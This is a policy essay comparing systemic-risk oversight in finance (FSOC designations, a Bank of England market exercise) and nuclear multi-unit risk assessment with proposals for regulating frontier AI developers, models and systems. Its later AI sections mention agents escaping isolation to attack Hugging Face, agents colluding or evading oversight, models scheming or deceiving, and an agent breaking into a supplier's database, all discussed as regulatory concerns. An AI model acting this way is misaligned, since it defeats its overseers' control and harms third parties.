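Financial companies other than banks can also endanger the system, as AIG showed. After the crisis, Congress gave FSOC the power to place such companies under the Federal Reserve's supervision. It can do this if a company's severe financial trouble, or the nature and scale of its activities, could threaten US financial stability. Two-thirds of the council's voting members must agree, including its chair, the Treasury Secretary.

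FSOC designated AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife in 2013 and 2014. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal judge overturned its designation, partly because the council had not considered the costs of designation or assessed how likely MetLife was to get into financial trouble. By late 2018 none of the four was still designated.

Since then the council has changed its approach with each administration. Under guidance from 2019, the council was to address risky activities across the market first and designate a company only if that failed. In 2023 it dropped both this order of priority and the requirement for a cost-benefit analysis. In March 2026 it voted unanimously to propose restoring both, according to the U.S. Treasury. Under the proposal, *Authority To Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), the council would first notify the relevant regulator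 of a risk and ask what it planned to do. The council would also tell a company it was considering for designation what steps the company could take to avoid it.

The proposal would also set a higher threshold for what counts as a threat. The 2023 approach included events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support the economy. The proposal would require harm great enough to inflict "severe damage on the broader U.S. economy".

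Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the council would "focus first on risks that arise from specific activities and practices across markets" (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). This approach has a clear advantage when many firms do the same dangerous thing. Critics of designation, as described by Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), point out that designating only one firm would let the others continue without the extra costs. The IAA, which represents investment advisers, and other trade groups argued that designation should be a last resort.

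Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC* (2026), a joint letter with two other advocacy groups, objects that the change would make it harder to designate companies that endanger the financial system. An activity-based approach also needs a regulator with authority over the activity. If no agency has that authority, FSOC may lose valuable time writing to agencies before it turns to the company. The proposal partly allows for this, because FSOC could still designate a company if a risk is not adequately addressed in practice.

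FSOC and the Basel Committee also disagree about whether to consider the likelihood of failure. FSOC would estimate it before designating a company, whereas the Basel Committee ignores it when scoring banks. Supporters of FSOC's approach can argue that imposing costs on a company that is very unlikely to fail has little benefit. But such estimates are least reliable for rare events, and AIG had an excellent credit rating until shortly before its rescue.

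*Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by CIGFO, a council of inspectors general, suggests that FSOC has made little use of the power. FSOC's designations committee was supposed to meet every quarter, but it did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, because FSOC had not selected any company to consider. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that FSOC had finalized the new guidance.

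### Testing a whole market

Between June 2023 and November 2024, the Bank of England ran a "system-wide exploratory scenario" to study what happens when many firms react to the same shock. Systemic scores and designations don't show this. About 50 firms took part in the exercise, including banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and clearing houses.

The Bank described a sudden ten-day shock to world markets, in which bond yields rose sharply and a hedge fund failed, and asked each firm what it would do. It then combined the answers, worked out how the firms' actions would affect prices and one another, and presented the worsened situation to them in a second round. An ordinary stress test gives each bank a fixed scenario, so it doesn't include the effects of the firms' own reactions.

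In its final report, the Bank found that the firms' collective behaviour made the initial shock worse. Some funds expected to borrow more from banks during the crisis than the banks were willing to lend. Each side's plan might have looked sensible to its own supervisor, and the Bank saw the conflict only when it compared them. The market for UK government bonds held up, partly because certain pension-linked funds had built larger buffers after nearly causing a collapse in 2022. The market for sterling corporate bonds came under more strain.

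The Bank was studying markets rather than grading firms, so no firm had to pass or fail. That probably helped firms answer frankly, but the results still depended on what they said they would do. US authorities also held a tabletop exercise on geopolitical risk in 2026. FSOC discussed it at a July meeting, but the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of that meeting gives no comparable findings.

### One reactor at a time

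Nuclear regulators typically license each reactor separately, after reviewing both its design and its site. Reactors on one site may share an assessment of earthquakes and floods, but in the United States each has its own operating licence. US design rules restrict sharing safety equipment between reactors. An operator that wants to share it must show that it could still shut down the other reactors safely "in the event of an accident in one unit", wording that assumes one accident at a time.

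To estimate the risk, engineers use probabilistic risk assessment, which the US *Reactor Safety Study* first applied to whole nuclear plants in 1975. They list events that could start an accident, then trace which safety systems would have to fail before the reactor's core overheated. Suppose a reactor loses its outside power once in 50 years, its backup generators all fail one time in 1,000, and the crew then has a 10% chance of failing to restore power in time. The yearly frequency of core damage by this route is

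0.02 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 2 × 10^-6

Adding up all the routes gives the core damage frequency. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark is 10^-4 a year, or one accident in 10,000 years of reactor operation. Further stages of the assessment estimate how much radioactive material would escape and how many people it would harm.

These figures are for one reactor. A site with six reactors that each just met the benchmark could have a core damage frequency of up to 6 × 10^-4, and no single reactor's figure would show how often several would fail together.

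### What happened at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which had six reactors. The three that were running shut down, and backup generators started. Less than an hour later a tsunami, about twice as high as the operator had prepared for, flooded the site and left only one emergency generator in service. Over the next few days the cores of units 1, 2 and 3 melted.

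The tsunami was a common cause, because it disabled equipment at several reactors at once. The accidents also made one another worse. An explosion at unit 1 damaged cables that workers had laid to bring power to unit 2. Hydrogen from unit 3 flowed through shared ducts into the building of unit 4, which also exploded, although its reactor contained no fuel. The same crews had to deal with all of this in the dark as radiation rose. But sharing equipment also helped. The surviving generator, at unit 6, also supplied unit 5, and both reactors avoided core damage.

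An assessment of a single reactor can include a tsunami and still miss most of this. It might correctly estimate how likely the wave is to damage unit 2, but assume that staff, spare pumps and fire engines would be free to help.

### How much a shared cause matters

Suppose two reactors each have a yearly core damage probability, p, of 10^-5. If their accidents are independent, the chance that both suffer one in the same year is

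p × p = 10^-5 × 10^-5 = 10^-10

Now suppose that a tenth of each reactor's risk comes from events that strike both, such as a flood. Engineers call this share the beta factor, β. The chance of a double accident becomes

βp + [(1 − β)p]^2 = 10^-6 + 8.1 × 10^-11 ≈ 10^-6

A double accident is now about 10,000 times more likely, even though each reactor's own accident probability hasn't changed. The chance that at least one reactor has an accident falls slightly, from 2 × 10^-5 to 1.9 × 10^-5, because some of the accidents now coincide. A regulator that checked only the separate probabilities, or added them up, would miss the increased risk of a double accident.

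AI agents may well have a beta factor higher than a tenth, since copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Agents built on different models might share weaknesses too, perhaps because developers trained them on similar text. Testers could estimate the overlap by giving two models the same 10,000 difficult supplier notices. If each model misread 100 notices and the errors were independent, only about one notice would be misread by both. If both misread the same 40, the beta factor would be about 0.4. The test would take few resources, but somebody would need access to both models and a reason to compare them.

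### What multi-unit assessment changed

Engineers knew about the problem before the Fukushima accident in 2011. A 1983 study of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, then planned with two reactors, estimated the risk of accidents at both. But regulators rarely required such work until Fukushima.

A multi-unit assessment starts by separating events that affect one reactor from those that could affect several. Engineers then look for shared equipment, identical parts that may have the same defect, and staff who would be needed at more than one reactor at the same time. They also assess how a radioactive release or explosion at one reactor would hinder work at a neighboring one. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Technical Approach to Probabilistic Safety Assessment for Multiple Reactor Units* (2019) describes methods of this kind. The results can include the chance of core damage anywhere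 on the site and the chance of damage to two or more cores.

Nuclear safety bodies made some changes without waiting for better calculations. In March 2012 the US regulator ordered operators to be able to cool every reactor on a site at the same time after losing normal power. The International Atomic Energy Agency also revised its design standards, which now call for designers to consider hazards that could affect several or all reactors on a site together.

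Assessing several reactors together remains harder than assessing one. A site with six reactors has 57 combinations of two or more that could fail together, and such failures are rare, so there is little data on them. Most assessments also cover only one site, though a large earthquake or a power grid failure could affect several.

### Data, an authority and a measure

To assess risks between units, finance and nuclear safety each first needed comparable data from every unit, an authority that could look across all units, and an agreed measure of the risk. AI has parts of the first two but not the third.

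| | Finance | Nuclear power | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared data | The same 13 indicators from at least 75 banks | Pooled records of equipment failures, including those with a common cause | Separate company reports, which need not cover interaction |
| Authority that sees all units | National supervisors, working through the Basel Committee and the FSB | A national regulator, and usually one operator for each site | The EU's AI Office and US state offices, each for the reports it receives |
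| Agreed measure | A bank's systemic score | Core damage frequency, for a reactor or a site | None |

Missing data may be the easiest gap to close. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* described "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry and recommended a system for reporting harm after models are released. If these harm reports also named the other models involved, officials could start to look for shared causes. The Basel Committee goes further by publishing the totals behind its scores, so that a bank can work out how its own decisions will affect its position.

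An authority that has all the data must still decide what to calculate. For purchasing agents, a useful measure might be how far prices rise when agents from different developers trade in a standard simulated market. This would capture how agents react to one another, as the Bank of England's exercise did for firms. The nuclear approach is better suited to the chlorine example, where many copies make the same mistake without being in contact.

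### A macroprudential system for AI

Mehta proposes adapting finance's approach to AI. Developers and outside researchers would report dangerous capabilities, security failures and signs of lost control to a government clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would pass the reports to specialist groups with response plans ready. The proposal would at first cover only models that developers use internally, so it would not apply to the software firm's purchasing agent, but Mehta expects it to extend to released models later.

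The main measure would be "effective compute-at-risk", which multiplies a model's training compute by its autonomy and its reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A model trained with 10^26 operations, with autonomy of 0.8 and reach of 0.5, would score

10^26 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 4 × 10^25

A higher score, too little testing or unreliable behaviour under pressure would each require more safeguards, such as isolation from networks or independent audits. The strictest requirements would fall on laboratories whose failure could harm the whole sector, just as large banks must hold extra capital. All requirements would tighten when capabilities advanced quickly. Mehta would also assign a minimum reach to very capable models, even in a sealed environment, because a model's reach can expand quickly. The attack on Hugging Face supports this rule, since OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated.

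Adding these scores across developers would have the same weakness as adding core damage frequencies, because the total would be the same whether or not the models shared a flaw. Mehta therefore proposes that the clearinghouse separately track what laboratories have in common, including training data, cloud providers, software tools and tests. It would raise an alert if, for instance, the same way of bypassing safeguards worked at two laboratories within one reporting period. Mehta acknowledges that nobody can yet measure these correlations properly and that banking needed decades of reporting to measure its own.

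### Objections to borrowing from banks and reactors

Many of the objections come from Mehta's own paper. Accountants can check a bank's capital against its balance sheet, but there is no equivalent check on an AI model's capability. Investors and lenders constantly reassess a bank's risk, whereas no market prices the danger of a laboratory's model. AI can change within weeks, while credit booms develop over years. If a bank's buffers fail, a central bank can lend it money, but there is no comparable remedy for a model that has escaped control.

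Together these differences might make the borrowed ratios and tiers look rigorous without making anyone safer. Mehta replies that the proposal copies the purpose of the banking rules, not their details, and that pilot exercises should test the measures before anyone relies on them. That is reasonable, but the pilots are still only a plan, and the paper contains no experiments. Its measures also depend on judgements that a laboratory would have a strong incentive to make in its own favour. Banks have done this with their own risk models, which is why the latest Basel rules limit how far those models can reduce a bank's requirements.

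A central authority could also abuse its power. Mehta warns that a government might use safety reporting as a cover for monitoring what laboratories' models can do, punish laboratories it dislikes, or demand hidden access to models. The paper suggests limiting how officials may use the data and making the system expire unless legislators renew it. Smaller developers worry that only the largest companies could afford to comply.

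The nuclear comparison also has problems. Like aircraft engineers, nuclear engineers have failure records for their equipment. They also know how many reactors are on a site and how they are connected, whereas an AI agent may interact with thousands of others that its developer doesn't know about. Even for reactors, an estimated probability can be wrong if the assessment leaves out an important event. The operator of Fukushima had safety assessments, but it had not prepared for a tsunami as high as the one that hit the plant.

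However, a regulator can learn something about shared causes without estimating probabilities. It could ask which critical services run on the same model, whether they have a substitute, and what would happen if every copy made the same mistake on the same day. Nuclear engineers ask similar questions about a pump that serves two reactors before they estimate how often it will fail.

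## Would a law built around the developer or the system work better?

Banking law mostly regulates companies, and some writers think AI law should too. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a law on frontier AI should identify large developers by their spending and then examine all their risky activities. Others would keep the model as the trigger for regulation, or put more duties on whoever builds a product such as the purchasing agent.

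The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a law can use one unit to decide whom it covers and another to decide what they must assess. Ball and Ramakrishnan object mainly to using the model to decide whom a law covers. They accept that a covered developer would still have to test its models.

### Why the model may be a poor target

In September 2024, the month Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It did much better than other leading models at mathematics and coding. A smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many of them, although its training almost certainly used less compute than SB 1047's threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that compute thresholds were already missing models with somewhat dangerous capabilities. They expected the most powerful models to pass any such threshold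 within a few years, at which point the law would cover too much. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations suggests that thresholds have kept missing capable models for longer than Ball and Ramakrishnan expected.

Counting the operations could also become harder. Suppose a developer uses a covered model to find a better architecture, then uses that architecture to train a second model with far less compute. Legislators would have to decide whether the law should cover the second model because the first was used to design it, and whether the answer changes if human researchers did half the work. Ball and Ramakrishnan think legislators could settle such questions, but that states might settle them differently, and that companies would have a reason to train just below the compute threshold.

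Some dangers come from a developer's conduct rather than a model's properties, so testing the model would not reveal them. For example, a developer might guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such theft.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also base an argument on how models interact. In one of their examples, a developer has a very capable agent that lacks dangerous biological data and a much weaker model that has some. Each might pass its own assessment, but together they could pose a serious risk. A rule that applies to the developer could require it to consider both. Such a rule would work only for models under one developer's control, so it would not help with the suppliers' agents in the steel market.

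### A trigger based on spending

Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Only research aimed at general abilities comparable to human reasoning or better counts, so a bank that spends $1 billion on fraud detection would be outside the law. They estimate that five to ten American companies work at the frontier. Legislators could change the amount, count only spending on compute, or combine spending with a compute threshold.

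A spending test gives different results from the revenue test in California and New York. The start-up in an earlier example had raised $5 billion but earned only $40 million, so the two states give it only light duties. If it spent $1.5 billion on research last year, Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would cover it in full. The supermarket chain's subsidiary, which trained an identical model, is a large developer in both states because of the chain's revenue, but the sample wording would not cover it if it spent $400 million. Spending is probably a better sign than revenue that a company is working at the frontier, but the two models in this example are equally dangerous.

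A law could also use the number of users as its trigger. A draft statute by Ball sets a threshold of 25 million monthly US users, averaged over a year and added up across similar products and affiliated companies. It counts natural persons who log in or call the API. Thousands of factories could therefore depend on the purchasing agent while the count included only a few engineers at the software firm.

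A law with a company trigger does not have to define a "new" model. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a developer could report at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or deploying, and how it had looked for them. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase capability or risk, including a decision to integrate an existing model into a new system.

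A law built around the developer would suit a model that changes slightly every night, since the developer would report on the whole period rather than on each version. It could also cover a developer that connected its own model to a payment tool. If a software firm connected the tool instead, the developer would have made no new decision, so it might have nothing to disclose until its next regular report.

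### Objections to regulating the company

The most serious objection is that a small rival could spend $6 million distilling a frontier model and remain far below the $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to the risks from models behind the frontier. If dangerous capabilities spread widely, they favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. They are wary of restricting who may possess a powerful model, because this would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation. They also reply that the leading developers would still pose distinctive risks, such as capable agents that scheme against their developers during training.

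They are probably right about the leading developers, but that doesn't answer the objection. A trigger based on the company helps officials learn about new dangers early. Legislators would need something else for older dangers that have become cheap to reproduce.

A developer might also split itself into several companies that each spend less than $1 billion. Courts and regulators have dealt with such tricks before. Courts can disregard a sham company's separate identity, for example, and bank regulators look at who controls whom. Ball and Ramakrishnan also say that so few companies work at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. Their sample wording does not add up affiliates' spending, though a legislature could easily fix that. Two independent companies that openly divide the work are a harder case. If one spends $600 million pretraining a model and releases the weights, and the other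 spends $600 million on reinforcement learning, neither is covered.

A law built around the developer could burden harmless work, because a developer above the threshold would have duties even in a year when all its projects were routine. Legislators could limit this burden by setting the threshold high, which would spare start-ups, and by requiring extra disclosures only for major decisions.

Finally, testers can't run a benchmark on a company, so they have to examine what a developer makes to find out whether it is careful. Ball and Ramakrishnan would let the developer decide what counts as a separate model, as long as an up-to-date document describes how each publicly available one should behave. That works better for documents than for tests, because one document can describe ten versions of a model, but a test of the version without a payment tool may reveal little about the version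 that has one. The law would still have to specify which versions and tools the tests must include, as the EU Code tries to do.

### The case for keeping the model

A regulator can learn a good deal about a model before anyone uses it, because the developer can estimate its compute before training and test it before release. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a strong correlation between compute and capability "for a given type of AI model". Reasoning models like o1 were in effect a new type, so regulators could not infer their abilities from the correlation seen in earlier models.

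A fault in a model can also affect every product built on it. Suppose 2,000 firms build purchasing agents on one model that tends to treat forged invoices as genuine. The developer can look for the fault once, retrain the model and pass the correction on to all 2,000 firms. The firms can only work around the fault, each by adding its own invoice checks.

Ball and Ramakrishnan use similar reasoning to criticise rules aimed at AI's users. If a model learned during training to deceive people, its users generally have little ability to detect this. That is a strong reason to assess the model, even in a law whose coverage depends on spending. Assessing the model helps less once the developer has released the weights, because the developer can't make anyone install a corrected version.

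A law could keep the model as its trigger but use capability instead of compute to decide which models it covers. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, write a definition based on relevant capabilities and keep it current. This could cover an efficient model that a compute threshold misses. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous properties, since finding one would bring new duties. Outside testers could reduce this problem if they had access to models that the law did not yet cover.

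### The case for regulating systems

The software firm decides how much the purchasing agent can spend, which invoices it reads and when a manager must approve an order. A rule for systems would require the firm to assess those choices. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that safety is often a property of "the systems and processes in which a model is embedded", but they still prefer to regulate large developers because they expect those companies to build and control most of the widely used systems. That may be right for chatbots but is less obviously right for purchasing, where a specialist firm may know the customers better.

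Rules for systems can reach many companies and many uses of AI. HB 1709, a bill Texas legislators considered until March 2025, would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI used in decisions that could materially affect a consumer's access to services or jobs. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an employer might have had to assess a social media site's algorithm before advertising a job there. They fear that such paperwork would discourage companies from experimenting. A narrower rule might avoid much of the paperwork, for instance by covering only agents that can spend more than a set amount without approval.

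A bigger difficulty is that a rule for systems needs somebody who controls the system. The software firm controls its agent and each supplier controls another, but nobody controls the steel negotiations as a whole. If the agents all traded on one online marketplace, the law could make its operator watch prices and pause trading, as stock exchanges do when shares fall too fast. Buyers and sellers who negotiate by email have no such operator. A register of agents would help officials identify the participants, but it wouldn't make any of them responsible for the combined effect. Competition authorities study whole markets, but US antitrust law generally punishes price-fixing only where there is an agreement, and agents might learn to keep prices high without one.

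### Three federal proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares three major proposals on frontier AI from members of Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None is law, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

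| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Main control | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Approval before an advanced model's release | Federal safety standards, with tests before internal or external deployment |
| Who evaluates | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
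| Displaces stronger state laws? | No | No | No |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as drafted in July, shows how a federal law might combine several units of assessment. It starts with a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, as the state laws do. A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. For "very large" developers, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Hashim and colleagues do not report whether Trahan's revision kept these definitions.

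The start-up with $40 million in yearly revenue would become a large developer once its three-year spending passed $50 million. But the spending test applies only to companies that have trained, or started to train, a frontier model. The July bill would therefore not cover a company that spent $20 billion on very efficient models, each trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The regulator could not fix this, because the bill allows it to raise the thresholds but not to lower them.

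Several other parts of the July text bear on problems in the state laws:

- A "substantial modification" is a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for a new risk assessment, such as "adding a new feature". A payment tool that the developer added could qualify. Extra reinforcement learning is less clearly covered, which reverses the position in California and New York.
- Losing control of a frontier model is a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, reads this as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. The attack on Hugging Face would then have been reportable.
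- Catastrophic risk must still arise from "a single incident". An earlier draft had no such requirement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, so thousands of small frauds would have been easier to count together.

### Would any of them require tests of interaction?

The July FRONTIER Act would not expressly require developers to assess how their models are integrated into other companies' systems or interact with other models. Developers' frameworks would have to apply to each frontier model and cover nine subjects, which include neither. Unlike the state laws, the Act has no separate subject for models that get around oversight during internal use, though developers would have to review their assessments before using a model internally. The regulator would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and these requirements must "at a minimum" address the listed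 subjects. It could therefore try to add tests of interacting agents, but a developer might challenge such a rule as going beyond the statute.

Licensed verification organisations would review very large developers' frameworks, governance, monitoring and safeguards. They would mostly assess each company's own practices, which could include how it tests groups of agents but not how a competitor's agents behave.

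Hashim and colleagues mention no duty to test interaction in the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act draft, but their comparison is short and the detailed provisions might contain one. As they describe it, the MONITOR Act ties approval to a model's release. That gives the regulator a strong position before the software firm starts building, but the firm's later choice of tools would not obviously need approval.

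The SAFE AI Act draft goes further into a developer's internal work. It would let CAISI require companies to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and to limit how fast capabilities grow. CAISI could presumably use the oversight power to demand tests of whether groups of agents evade their supervisors. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If the purchasing agent broke into a supplier's database, the supplier might be able to recover its losses from the model's developer, even though another company built the agent. A claim over higher steel prices would be much weaker, because each agent would only have bargained. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

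The political argument for these bills has relied heavily on interaction between AI agents. In September, Schiff warned about "rogue collusive AI agents" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). Days later, in a letter to the Senate published by ARI (2026), advocacy groups cited the summer's "multi-agent AI incidents" as a reason to act. They asked for independent evaluations of AI models and AI development, but not for tests of agents from different companies. The incidents may explain this, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face all belonged to OpenAI.

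### What would happen to the state laws

The July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from passing new laws on frontier developers' transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*. By December, none of the three proposals included such a ban, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift". The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

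SB 53 and the RAISE Act could therefore remain in force alongside any of the three. A developer might have to assess one unit under federal law and report on another to the states, for instance if a new tool counted as a modification under federal law but not in California. That would mean extra work, but a company could comply with both even if the definitions differed.

The executive branch is considering a different company-based design. Lawfare describes a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind every frontier developer. The government would supervise it, and appeals would go to the federal courts. Because rival developers would all be members, the organisation could require them to test their agents against one another, which no developer can arrange alone. Critics worry that the industry would capture it.

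### Which choice solves which problem?

The running example separates the choices fairly clearly.

| Problem | Spending trigger | Compute trigger at 10^26 | Rules for systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading developer trains a very capable model with 9 × 10^25 operations | Covered | Missed | Covered only in products with regulated uses |
| A small company distils a dangerous model for $6 million | Missed | Missed | Covered only in products with regulated uses |
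| The software firm raises its agent's spending limit to $1 million | Developer might consider it | Developer might consider it | Firm must assess it, if the use is covered |
| Agents evade oversight together inside the developer's laboratory | Covered, if the duties include internal conduct | Covered only above the threshold, with the same condition | Usually missed |
| Agents from several companies push up steel prices | Missed | Missed | Missed, unless someone runs the market |

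A spending trigger looks best for deciding which developers should have the heaviest duties. It would keep a leading company covered even as its methods became more efficient, and it would suit duties on security and internal use. Legislators could add a capability test to cover small companies with unusually dangerous models. Covered developers should also have to test actual model versions with realistic tools, because a well-run company can still release a dangerous model.

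The software firm should have some duties of its own, since only it knows when the spending limit changes. These duties could be light. A firm with 30 employees can't investigate whether a frontier model is deceptive, but it can test its payment controls and tell the developer when the agent does something alarming.

For the steel market, Congress would have to give a public body the power to collect information from several companies and run their agents together. CAISI or a self-regulatory organisation could do the technical work. Somebody would still need the authority to act on the results, perhaps by ordering changes to several agents even when each had passed its own test.
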